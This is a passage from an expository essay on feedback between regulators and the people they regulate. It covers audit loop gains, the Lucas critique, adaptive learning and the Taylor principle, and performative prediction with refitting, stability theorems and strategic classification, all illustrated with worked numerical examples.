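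### When the new response destabilises the loop

Suppose the tax authority's estimate of 0.5 comes from years in which it varied the number of audits without explaining why. It wants to remove 80 percent of the error each round, so it sets K to 1.6, which gives a loop gain of 0.8. Once it publishes the rule, firms understand that extra audits will continue until violations fall, so improving their bookkeeping is worth the expense, and b rises to 1.5. This triples the loop gain to 2.4, so the loop diverges even though the estimate was correct under the old rule.

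The authority can choose a safe K if it knows how far b might move. If b could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, any K below about 1.33 keeps the loop stable. K = 1 is the best choice for the worst case. The error then halves each round if b is at either extreme, changing sign each time if b is 1.5. If the authority's figures are one period old, the loop gain must stay below 1 instead of 2, so K must stay below 0.67.

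Lucas argued against keeping rules secret, although in this example the trouble starts when the authority explains its rule. When a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out only gradually and may mistake the new policy for random variation, so nobody can predict how their behaviour will change. If the government announces and explains a rule, economists have some hope of estimating the new response from earlier changes of rule. On this view, publishing the rule may raise b, but it also makes b easier to predict. This helps only if the authority chooses K for the response it expects after publication.

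### How much the critique matters in practice

The logic of the critique is hard to dispute, but economists have disagreed for decades about the size of the effect. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Several studies had found relationships that stayed the same when policy changed, and Ericsson and Irons added their own example, the demand for money in the United Kingdom.

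This is puzzling, because American monetary policy seems to have changed a great deal around 1980. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tried to explain it by simulating economies in which people look ahead and understand the central bank's rule, so the critique holds by construction. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one rule and 120 under another, both similar to rules estimated for the Federal Reserve. He then fitted a simple model without expectations to the simulated data and applied a Chow test, a standard check for whether a model's coefficients differ between two periods.

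The test rarely detected the change. Rudebusch simulated 5,000 histories for every combination of economy and rules. In the median forward-looking case, the test found a break in 6 percent of the histories, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The highest share was 15.8 percent. The coefficients also changed little, so the test's weakness does not fully explain the result. The result depended on how sensitive the economy was to interest rates. In a simpler version of the model, doubling that sensitivity nearly doubled some of the changes in the coefficients.

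Lubik and Surico (2006) argue in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* that tests of this kind are likely to miss the effect. The Chow test assumes that random disturbances are equally large in both periods, but the American economy became much steadier after the early 1980s. In their simulations, a change in the central bank's rule altered the size of the disturbances as well as the coefficients, which kept the test from detecting the change in the coefficients. Once they allowed for the change in the size of the disturbances, they found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual American data.

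The two simulations also model different policy changes. Rudebusch's method works only if the economy is stable under both rules, so he raised the weakest estimated responses to inflation until they were strong enough for stability. Lubik and Surico kept the early response weak, and their simulated economy moved from a state where expectations could be self-fulfilling to one where they could not. A moderate change of rule may therefore leave behaviour much the same, but behaviour may change more when the new rule takes the economy across a stability limit.

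Modelling people's expectations may not solve the problem, because a model can include expectations and still describe them wrongly. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models were less stable across policy changes than backward-looking models that fitted the data better.

All this evidence concerns whole economies, where a change in the interest rate has a modest effect on most decisions. The tax credit is probably a better guide to specialised regulation, because it directly changes the cost of a decision that firms can bring forward or postpone. The estimated response to a rule is likely to be least reliable where the rule matters a great deal to the people it covers and their plans depend on its future.

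### Learning what to expect

Lucas's examples mostly assume that people already know the rule and forecast its effects correctly, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, object that it requires too much knowledge, because the right forecast depends on what everyone else is forecasting. They prefer to assume that "economic agents should be about as smart as economists", meaning in practice that people estimate a simple forecasting model and update it as new data arrive. This learning may or may not lead them to an equilibrium with correct expectations.

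The condition for reaching it depends on how expectations affect outcomes. Suppose that taxpayers have to file their returns before they know how many audits there will be. With the numbers from the first audit example, the violation rate is 20 − 2 × expected audits per hundred returns. The authority takes a quick sample of the returns and then carries out 0.75 audits per hundred returns for every percentage point of violations, so

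actual audits = 15 − 1.5 × expected audits.

This has the form outcome = α + β × expectation, with α = 15 and β = −1.5. Economists call the right-hand side the map T, because it turns what people expect into what happens. If taxpayers expect six audits, 8 percent of returns contain violations and the authority carries out six audits, so the expectation is correct. For any β other than 1, the correct expectation is α/(1 − β).

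Evans and McGough use the same kind of equation to introduce learning in a model of farm prices. Growers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down.

Suppose taxpayers start by expecting seven audits. The next table compares two ways of learning. Some expect the same number of audits as last year. Others expect the average of all past outcomes, counting their first guess as one of them.

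| Year | Expected, copying last year | Actual | Expected, averaging | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.50 | 7.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 8.25 | 5.75 | 6.38 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 2.63 | 5.96 | 6.06 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 11.06 | 5.98 | 6.02 |

Copying multiplies the distance from six by −1.5 each year, so the swings above and below six grow. In the fifth year, taxpayers who copy expect so many audits that nobody cheats. Taxpayers who average are within 0.02 of the correct expectation by the fourth year, although the authority and the taxpayers' incentives are the same in both cases.

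To see why, suppose that people move their expectation a share w of the way towards each new outcome. The distance from equilibrium is then multiplied each time by

1 − w(1 − β).

This has the same form as the audit loop in the first section, with w(1 − β) in place of the loop gain, so learning converges if w(1 − β) is between 0 and 2. With β = −1.5, w has to be below 0.8, so copying, where w = 1, does not converge. Averaging lowers w to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so it soon drops below any limit. Itkin's learning agents, who moved a tenth of the way each time, would also converge with this β.

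Expectational stability, or E-stability, is the condition for convergence when people adjust their expectations in very small steps. The expectation then moves at a rate proportional to T(expectation) − expectation, where T(expectation) is the outcome that the expectation produces. It approaches equilibrium if the slope of T is below 1. A steep negative slope doesn't prevent convergence, because each small step still goes in the right direction. With a slope above 1, a mistaken expectation produces an outcome even further from equilibrium on the same side, so even people who adjust slowly by averaging past outcomes move away from equilibrium.

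Sophisticated reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Suppose taxpayers know the whole model and try to work out the right expectation by argument alone. If everyone expects seven audits, there will be 4.5, so they should expect 4.5. But if everyone expects 4.5, there will be 8.25, and repeating the argument produces the same growing swings as copying. Evans and McGough describe research on when such reasoning leads everyone to the same equilibrium, and note that the conditions can be quite strict.

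E-stability also doesn't show how long learning takes. With a slope of 0.95, a group that averages past outcomes still has about 84 percent of its initial error in round 50 and needs more than a million rounds to halve it. Slopes this high are plausible where expectations reinforce themselves. For example, if an agency has a fixed number of inspectors, firms that expect little enforcement violate more, which spreads the inspectors more thinly and makes the expectation nearly correct.

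If people suspect that the authority has changed its rule, they have good reason to give recent outcomes more weight instead of averaging over their whole past, because old outcomes are a poor guide to the new rule. This raises w. A regulator that often revises its rule can therefore make people's learning less stable, even if each version of the rule would be easy to learn if it lasted.

Some evidence suggests that people learn in roughly this way. Evans and McGough cite a model of hyperinflation by Marcet and Nicolini that fits South America's repeated episodes if it assumes that people learn from experience, but conflicts with the facts if it assumes rational expectations. They also report that laboratory experiments support a similar model. In surveys, people's expectations always differ substantially, whereas most standard models with rational expectations imply that everyone expects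 the same thing. This evidence makes learning a more realistic assumption than perfect foresight, but it does not establish how much weight people give to recent events.

### The Taylor principle

*Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter* (Preston, 2005) recounts Friedman's 1968 argument that expectations of inflation can reinforce themselves when a central bank fixes its interest rate. Suppose the bank sets the rate a little too low. People begin to expect inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper after allowing for inflation. They spend more, prices rise, and they expect still more inflation.

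A one-line model shows how a central bank can prevent this. Measure inflation from its target and the interest rate from its normal level. Suppose that inflation equals expected inflation minus c times the real interest rate, and that the bank sets its rate at φ times expected inflation. Then

inflation = [1 − c(φ − 1)] × expected inflation.

The expression in square brackets is the slope of T. It is below 1 exactly when φ is above 1, so the bank has to raise its rate by more than the rise in inflation. This requirement is called the Taylor principle, after the economist John Taylor. With c = 0.5 and φ = 1.5, the slope is 0.75 and people can learn to expect the target. With φ = 0.86, the slope is 1.07. If people then expect whatever inflation was last time, a deviation from the target doubles in about ten rounds. If they expect the average of past inflation, the deviation grows by only about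 a third in eighty rounds, so a central bank could violate the principle for years before the consequences became obvious.

Bullard and Mitra (2002), in *Learning about monetary policy rules*, applied the same idea to a fuller model. In this kind of model, inflation equals δ times expected inflation plus κ times the output gap. The output gap is the difference between actual output and the economy's normal capacity. The weight δ is slightly below 1 because firms value future profits a little less than present ones, and κ measures how strongly a busy economy raises prices. The central bank raises its rate by φπ for each point of inflation and by φy for each point of the output gap. If it responds to current figures, the condition is

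κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − δ)φy > 0.

Under this condition, a permanent rise in inflation has to raise the interest rate by more than one for one. If inflation stays one point higher and everyone expects it, the equation for inflation implies an output gap higher by (1 − δ)/κ. The bank's rate then rises by φπ + φy(1 − δ)/κ, which has to be more than 1. A response to output can make up for a weak response to inflation, but usually only slightly. With δ = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and φy = 0.5, the minimum for φπ falls only from 1 to 0.95.

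Bullard and Mitra wanted such a rule to leave only one stable equilibrium with rational expectations, and to allow people who start with wrong beliefs to learn that equilibrium. They found that a rule that responds strongly to inflation and only slightly to other variables reliably meets both conditions. The second condition is necessary because, as Evans and McGough point out, people may be unable to learn an equilibrium even when it is unique.

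In Bullard and Mitra's model, people forecast only one period ahead. Preston argues that this is too short, because a household that does not know how others form their beliefs has to forecast its income, inflation and interest rates far into the future to decide what to spend now. Forecasting further ahead changes how the economy moves, but the Taylor principle still determines whether people can learn the equilibrium. Preston also found that they cannot learn it if the central bank responds only to outside disturbances and ignores inflation and output. Such a rule does nothing to correct mistaken expectations, even when it prescribes the best action for every possible disturbance.

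The Taylor principle is less reliable in models that include investment in equipment and buildings, where it does not always guarantee a unique equilibrium that people can learn (Duffy and Xiao, 2011, *Investment and Monetary Policy*). It works better if firms face realistic costs of changing their capital, or if the central bank also responds to output or changes interest rates gradually. The rule that Taylor proposed in 1993 produced such an equilibrium in all three versions of the model that Duffy and Xiao compared, so they still consider the principle a useful rough guide.

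The Taylor principle means that a regulator can respond too weakly as well as too strongly. Delay sets an upper limit on the loop gain, while self-reinforcing expectations set a lower limit on the strength of the regulator's response. When information is slow and expectations are volatile, the range between these limits may be narrow.

### What happened around 1979

American monetary policy is a possible test, because inflation was high in the 1970s and fell after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979. Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated the Fed's rule before and after his appointment. They found that under the earlier rule inflation could rise simply because people expected it to, and that the later rule was stabilising. NBER's summary of their work, *Sound Monetary Policy Supports a Healthy Economy* (1998),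 reports that before Volcker the Fed let real short-term interest rates drift down while expected inflation rose.

Rudebusch collected their estimates and Taylor's, and added a third set by estimating a version of the rule from Estrella and Fuhrer separately for each period.

| Estimate | Period | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1960–1979 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
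| Taylor | 1987–1997 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| Clarida and colleagues | 1960 to mid-1979 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Clarida and colleagues | mid-1979 to 1996 | 2.62 | 0.83 |
| Estrella and Fuhrer's version | 1966–1980 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| Estrella and Fuhrer's version | 1980–1996 | 1.88 | 0.46 |

The first two pairs fit the Taylor principle well, with a response to inflation below 1 before 1979 and well above 1 afterwards. The third pair does not fit as well because the early response to inflation is already above 1, although its standard error of 0.34 means the true value could be lower. The larger change in this pair is in the response to output, which falls by more than half.

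That pattern fits better with Orphanides's view that the Fed over-corrected. It also makes the quality of the Fed's information important. Economists who estimate these rules usually use figures that statisticians revised years later, while the Fed had to act on the figures it had at the time. The output gap is especially uncertain because nobody can observe the economy's capacity directly. If the Fed followed the early rule in the third pair and believed that output was 4 percent below capacity when it was at capacity, it would eventually have set its interest rate about four points too low, even though it raised the rate by more than one point for each point rise in inflation.

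The two explanations call for different remedies. If the Fed responded too weakly to inflation, it needed a stronger response, but if it responded strongly to a false reading of output, it needed better measurements or less confidence in the ones it had. Lubik and Surico show that a change from a weak to a strong response to inflation can reproduce the later fall in economic volatility, though this does not rule out other causes. People's learning from past data could also have made either mistake worse. Evans and McGough cite work by Orphanides and Williams in which such learning can keep inflation high for long periods unless the central bank responds strongly enough.

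## Refitting a rule to behaviour it has already changed

Regulators and the people they regulate both learn by watching a rule's results. Suppose a tax authority uses a statistical model to choose which returns to audit. It estimates the model from last year's returns, uses it for a year, then re-estimates it from the new ones. But taxpayers prepared the new returns with the old model in mind, so the authority keeps fitting its rule to behaviour that an earlier version has already changed.

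*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) models this process mathematically. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank charges applicants more interest because it predicts they are likely to default, it makes them more likely to default. The paper is about machine learning, where companies routinely refit their models to new data, but the mathematics applies to any regulator that fits its rule to recent data.

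### Stable rules and optimal rules

The rule θ consists of one or more numbers, such as the weights in a scoring formula. The distribution map D gives the behaviour that follows from each rule, so D(θ) describes the characteristics and outcomes of the whole population of cases once θ is in force. A loss function measures how badly a rule does on a single case, for instance by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes. Each round, the regulator collects data from D(θ) and adopts the rule with the lowest average loss on those data.

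A performatively stable rule is the best fit to the behaviour it produces, so refitting returns the same rule. A performatively optimal rule has the lowest average loss when each rule is judged on the behaviour it produces. A regulator can look for a stable rule by comparing alternatives on the data it has, but to find an optimal one it would have to know how people would behave under each alternative.

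The sensitivity ε limits how much behaviour can change with the rule. Perdomo and colleagues measure a change in behaviour by the earth mover's distance, the average distance cases have to move to turn one population into another. The map is ε-sensitive if changing the rule by one unit never moves the population by more than ε. When ε is zero, behaviour does not depend on the rule, and the stable and optimal rules are the same.

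Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics describes an inspectorate that publishes a risk score for factories, half of them old and half new. Without scores, 70 percent of old factories and 30 percent of new ones break the safety rules. Lenders charge more to factories with high risk scores, so those factories have less to spend on maintenance. The violation rate rises by two points for every ten points a score is above 50 percent, and falls by two for every ten points below.

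Let the score be 0.5 + θ for old factories and 0.5 − θ for new ones. The actual violation rate of old factories is then 0.5 + μ + εθ, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, so the best fit to the latest data is

new θ = μ + εθ.

| Rule | θ | Score of old factories | Their violation rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First refit | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Second refit | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
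| Third refit | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.188 |
| Stable rule | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal rule | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Refitting approaches the stable rule, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, very quickly. The average squared error after factories have responded is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at the optimal rule, μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. This rule overstates the risk of old factories by almost seven percentage points. The exaggeration reduces the error because it pushes old factories towards more violations and new ones towards fewer, which makes their outcomes closer to certain and so easier to predict.

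In every row of the table, half of all factories break the rules. The "optimal" rule reduces the inspectorate's forecasting errors but prevents no violations, and it widens the gap between old and new factories. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning (predicting present behaviour well) from steering (pushing behaviour towards something easier to predict). A loss function that counts only forecasting errors rewards this kind of steering, so a regulator that wants fewer violations has to include violations in its loss function.

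If bad scores instead shame factories into improving, the effect has the opposite sign. With the same strength of response, refitting gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and so on, converging on 0.167 and overshooting it by less each time. The optimal value in this case is 0.143, so the best forecast understates the differences between factories.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data produced under such a rule never give a reason to change it. An inspectorate can confirm that its rule is stable by refitting it and getting the same rule back. But it can learn little from those data about how factories would behave under a rule it has never tried, so years of consistent refits are poor evidence that the rule is good.

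### When refitting converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which refitting settles. It uses two properties of the loss function, γ and β. (This β is unrelated to the slope in the expectations model.) The loss is γ-strongly convex if its slope grows by at least γ for every unit that the rule moves away from its best value. It is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β when the rule or the data change by one unit. If both properties hold and

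ε < γ/β,

refitting converges to a unique stable rule from any starting point.

The proof follows one change of rule through the loop. Suppose the regulator moves its rule by a distance r.

1. Behaviour shifts by at most εr, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At the previous best fit, the slope of the average loss was zero. The shift in behaviour changes it by at most βεr, because the loss is smooth.
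3. If the new best fit lies a distance m from the old one, strong convexity makes the slope at the old one at least γm. So γm is at most βεr, and m is at most (εβ/γ)r.

Each refit therefore moves the rule at most ρ = εβ/γ times as far as the previous one. If ρ is below 1, the moves shrink and the rule approaches a single point. The full proof also covers rules at the edge of the permitted range, which this sketch leaves out. Ten rounds reduce the distance from the stable rule by a factor of about a thousand when ρ = 0.5, but the same reduction can take 135 rounds when ρ = 0.95. In the factory example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.2 and each move is a fifth of the one before.

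For a regulator, strong convexity means that one rule fits the data clearly better than its neighbours. If many rules fit almost equally well, a slight change in behaviour can move the best fit a long way. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the rule can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and the loss is proportional to the rule times the outcome. The best fit is then always at one end of the range. If the outcome moves even slightly in the same direction as the rule, refitting jumps between −1 and 1 forever.

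Smoothness means that a small change in behaviour only slightly changes how the regulator judges a rule. An agency that ignores up to ten accidents a year but treats an eleventh as a crisis would violate this condition. The limit on ε excludes populations that respond too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of these conditions fails, there are cases where refitting never settles. Their proof for regulators that see only a sample of cases also requires ε to stay below half the original limit.

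A regulator can increase γ by adding a penalty for moving away from a default rule. This makes refitting steadier, but the rule fits the data less well. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that a large enough penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

The stable and optimal rules are close together when behaviour responds weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. In the factory example, this bound is 0.4 if θ can lie between 0 and 1, and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is useless when people respond strongly, and researchers have constructed cases in which a stable rule has the highest possible loss.

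### People who change what the rule measures

The theorem holds regardless of why people respond to a rule, but strategic classification, a field that began with a 2016 paper by Hardt and other computer scientists, supplies a reason. A decision-maker announces a rule for sorting people, such as a formula for approving loans, and each person then decides whether changing their data is worth the effort or expense. The decision-maker tries to allow for this response when choosing the rule, so its best choice is a performatively optimal rule.

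Much of this research assumes that people respond to a rule by changing their data but not the qualities the data are meant to measure. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes such gaming from improvement. A student who moves to a weaker school to improve her class rank is gaming the admissions rule, while one who studies more becomes a better candidate. Regulators usually want improvement, so a high ε may be a sign of success. Podimata also notes that people rarely know the whole rule and differ in how easily they can adapt to it.

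Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting in a simulation of loan scoring. They drew on a public dataset for the records of 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict default from ten characteristics. Applicants could alter three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Altering them did not affect whether a person defaulted.

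Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty that rose with the square of the change. The best response was to shift each of the three characteristics by ε times its weight in the model, so ε measures how easily applicants can game the rule. Refitting settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when it was large. In a version with two characteristics, the rule swung back and forth at the larger ε.

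The theorem covers only a small part of this range. In Perdomo and colleagues' setup, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027. Only their lowest setting, 0.01, met this condition. At that value, a weight of one moves a characteristic by a hundredth of its standard deviation, so borrowers hardly game the score at all. The limit is therefore very conservative for this population. The data on borrowers are real, but the researchers chose how borrowers would respond, so the simulation can't show how strongly people game actual credit scores.

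### Responses that jump

Suppose an inspectorate forecasts the share of firms that will break a rule and inspects the whole industry if the forecast is one half or more. All firms comply when they expect inspection and violate the rule otherwise. If the forecast is 1, the inspectorate inspects, every firm complies, and the observed violation rate is 0. The inspectorate then refits its forecast to 0 and does not inspect, so every firm violates the rule. With continued refitting, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is as wrong as possible every time.

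This example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, has no stable forecast. The optimal forecast is exactly one half. With that forecast, the inspectorate always inspects and everybody complies, although the forecast is off by one half every year.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will come true even after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The inspection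 example has no such crossing because the outcome jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other.

Such jumps also occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where students receive help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are more likely to graduate than those just above it. Legal thresholds can have the same effect, so regulators should not assume that behaviour varies smoothly with the rule.

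### Populations that respond gradually

In the model so far, behaviour depends only on the present rule. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let it depend on past behaviour as well. They assume that a change of one unit in either the rule or the previous behaviour moves present behaviour by at most ε. Refitting then converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

which is a stricter condition than ε < γ/β.

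They use an example with β = γ, where the limit falls from 1 to 1/2, to show that the stricter condition is necessary. Behaviour each round equals 1 + ε × (previous behaviour) + ε × (rule), and the regulator sets the rule equal to the latest behaviour it observed. Each change in the rule is therefore 2ε times the previous one. The changes shrink by a fifth each round when ε = 0.4 and grow by a fifth when ε = 0.6, even though a population without memory would still settle at that value of ε.

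The limit falls because responses accumulate. With ε = 0.6, raising the rule by one unit and keeping it there moves behaviour by 0.6 in the first round, another 0.36 in the second and 0.216 in the third. The eventual change is 1.5 units, more than the change in the rule. A regulator that looks only at the first year after a reform would underestimate ε in such a population.

A slow response doesn't have this effect by itself. Brown and colleagues also model a population of several equal groups, in which one group responds to the present rule, another to the previous rule, and so on. Refitting converges more slowly as the number of groups rises, but the limit remains γ/β. Delay did lower the highest safe gain in the audit loop, because there the authority added every correction to the strictness already in place. A regulator that refits replaces the old rule completely, so late corrections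 do not accumulate.

Brown and colleagues simulated three such groups with the same credit data, using values of 1, 25 and 75 for ε. At 1 and 25, the rule settled both when the lender refitted it every round and when the lender waited three rounds for all groups to catch up. Waiting took fewer refits but more time. A rule that eventually treats everyone alike can still favour well-informed people while it is settling. With ε = 25, the group that learned of changes first received about 2.4 percent more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that learned last. Waiting reduced this advantage to 2.1 percent.

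### When a stable rule exists but is hard to find

If ρ is above 1 and behaviour varies continuously with the rule, a stable rule still exists under mild conditions, but refitting may never reach it. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no method is likely to find one quickly in every case.

A problem is computationally hard if every method of solving it takes time that grows explosively with the problem's size. For many problems, researchers can't prove this, so they show that a fast solution would also solve other problems for which no one has found a fast method. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even an approximately stable rule is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds when ρ is only slightly above 1, even if the loss is a simple square and behaviour responds linearly to the rule. Fast methods do exist when ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller margin.

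They also prove a limit that does not depend on computing power. Suppose a regulator can choose any rule, put it into force and find the best fit to the resulting behaviour. In the worst case, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parts in the rule. If each additional part doubled the number of trials, a rule with 30 parts would need about a billion.

These results matter less for simple rules. If a rule consists of one number and behaviour varies continuously with it, the regulator can try the middle of the range, see whether the best fit is higher or lower, and discard the other half. Ten trials narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, but could take ten years if people need a year to respond. The proofs also describe worst cases, and a real population may be much easier to regulate.

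Whether the problem is equally hard in ordinary strategic classification remains open, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it is easier. They prove that it is hard in an extended version, closer to what regulators do, where the decision-maker also influences the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

### Choosing at random between rules

A single stable rule may not exist, or may be hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the regulator choose among several rules at random. They call a mixture of rules stable if no single rule would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. An approximately stable mixture always exists, and any no-regret learner will find one.

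Regret is a learner's total loss minus the total loss that the best single rule would have had on the same data. A no-regret learner updates its rule so that, whatever data arrive, its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the inspection example, refitting to the latest data gives a squared error of 1 every round. A constant forecast of one half would have had an error of 1/4 per round on the same record, so regret reaches 75 after 100 rounds. If the inspectorate instead fitted its forecast to all past data, here by averaging the violation rates so far, its forecasts would be 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half. Its regret after 100 rounds would be about 2.5.

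Farina and Perdomo prove that if the regulator picks one of a no-regret learner's past rules at random, the mixture is stable to within the average regret per round. They assume nothing about how people respond, so behaviour may even change abruptly. The proof works because each round's data come from the rule then in force, so the loss on those data differs from its expected value only by chance, and these differences cancel out on average.

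The guarantee also covers several regulators whose rules affect the same people. Earlier results required the squares of the regulators' ρ values to add up to less than 1, so three regulators with ρ = 0.5 each would meet the condition but four would not. The new result only requires each regulator to use a no-regret method, however many regulators there are.

This kind of stability is weaker than the word suggests, because forecasts can settle while behaviour keeps changing. In the inspection example, firms comply one year and violate the next, forever, whether the inspectorate uses only the latest data or all of it. With all the data, the forecasts settle near one half, but forecasts slightly below one half still lead every firm to violate. A permanent forecast of exactly one half would have almost the same average error and lead to no violations.

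Time is another obstacle. For some loss functions, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. A website can refit its model every hour, but an authority that refits once a year would need decades to complete enough rounds.

A public authority would also find it hard to justify a random rule. If it drew a separate rule for each firm, two identical firms could face different requirements in the same year, although people usually expect the law to treat like cases alike. If it drew one rule for all firms each year, they would struggle to plan. Choosing at random which firms to inspect is much easier to defend, because every firm still faces the same requirements.

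The guarantee for the mixture also assumes that people respond to the rule the authority has drawn and ignore the lottery. That may be reasonable for a student who receives one prediction, but a company buying equipment to last fifteen years will consider all the rules it might face. Farina and Perdomo also cover behaviour that depends on the whole history of rules. In that case, their result applies only to the sequence of rules the authority actually used, and it compares those rules with others on the data this sequence produced. A single rule kept in force throughout might have produced quite different behaviour.

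### How little regulators know about ε

Most of these results depend on how sensitive people's response is to changes in the rule, which regulators rarely know. Brown and colleagues write that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed response exists, "let alone its sensitivity". They advise reading their theorems as conditional statements that refitting is sensible if people's response is not too sensitive.

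Past rule changes can give only a lower bound on the sensitivity ε, which is the largest response to any possible rule change. A weak response to one reform does not show that ε is low, because another reform might have a much larger effect. The value of ε also depends on the units in which the regulator measures rules and behaviour, so an estimate from one field means little in another.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map never changes, so the same rule must produce the same behaviour whenever it is in force. Reactive agents satisfy this assumption, but learning and anticipating agents don't. The basic theory therefore describes a regulator learning about a population that doesn't learn, the reverse of the model in which taxpayers learned about a fixed audit rule.

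An authority can at least watch how far its rule moves from one refit to the next. In the factory example, the moves were 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, each a fifth of the one before. If the moves grow instead, ρ is above 1 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Sampling error complicates this check when the authority sees only some of the cases. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for rules found by refitting, allowing for errors carried over from earlier rounds. The method assumes that the combined ρ is below 1, so it can't establish that refitting is safe.

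## Which side adjusts faster

The basic theory of refitting assumes that people have finished responding to a rule by the time the regulator collects new data. That depends on how quickly people adapt compared with how often the regulator revises the rule. If taxpayers settle into new habits within a few months and the authority revises its rule once a year, each year's figures show the full effect of the last revision. If the authority revises every month, the figures mix the effect of the latest revision with unfinished responses to earlier ones.

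In the first audit example, behaviour settled before each revision, and the number of audits rose smoothly towards five per hundred returns. Now suppose taxpayers close only 30 percent of the gap to their eventual response each quarter, and the authority revises quarterly. It keeps finding errors that its earlier revisions have not yet had time to correct, and adds more audits in response. By the fourth quarter it audits almost nine returns per hundred, and halfway through the second year the violation rate has dropped to 6.6 percent. With yearly revisions, the number of audits never goes above 5.6 per hundred.

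Let q be the share of the response that is still unfinished when the next revision comes. The largest loop gain that avoids overshoot is then

(1 − √q) / (1 + √q).

This is 1 if behaviour settles completely, 0.34 with yearly revisions and 0.09 with quarterly ones. The quarterly loop oscillates but still converges, because part of each response is immediate.

### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, responds. The leader chooses with the follower's response in mind. Each order of play has its own equilibrium. If the regulator leads, its best choice is the performatively optimal rule. If the agents lead, they choose the behaviour that serves them best after the regulator has refitted its rule to that behaviour.

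Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that updates less often leads, so the regulator doesn't necessarily lead just because it announces the rule. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the old filter hardly matters to them. Their clicks that week depend on how the filter reacts to the new emails, so they do best to write emails that provoke a mild reaction.

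People sometimes deliberately exploit a rule that adjusts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of Uber drivers who logged off together to create an artificial shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

A slow regulator, which gives agents time to learn between revisions, can approach its own leader equilibrium by trying slightly altered rules and moving towards those that work better. The proof assumes that the regulator's loss after agents respond is a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of the rule. Progress can be very slow because the guaranteed excess loss per revision shrinks with the fourth root of the number of revisions, so reducing it tenfold takes ten thousand times as many revisions. A fast regulator has an easier job because it only has to refit its rule to current behaviour. If the agents learn which behaviour brings the best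 reaction from the regulator, the average result approaches the agents' equilibrium.

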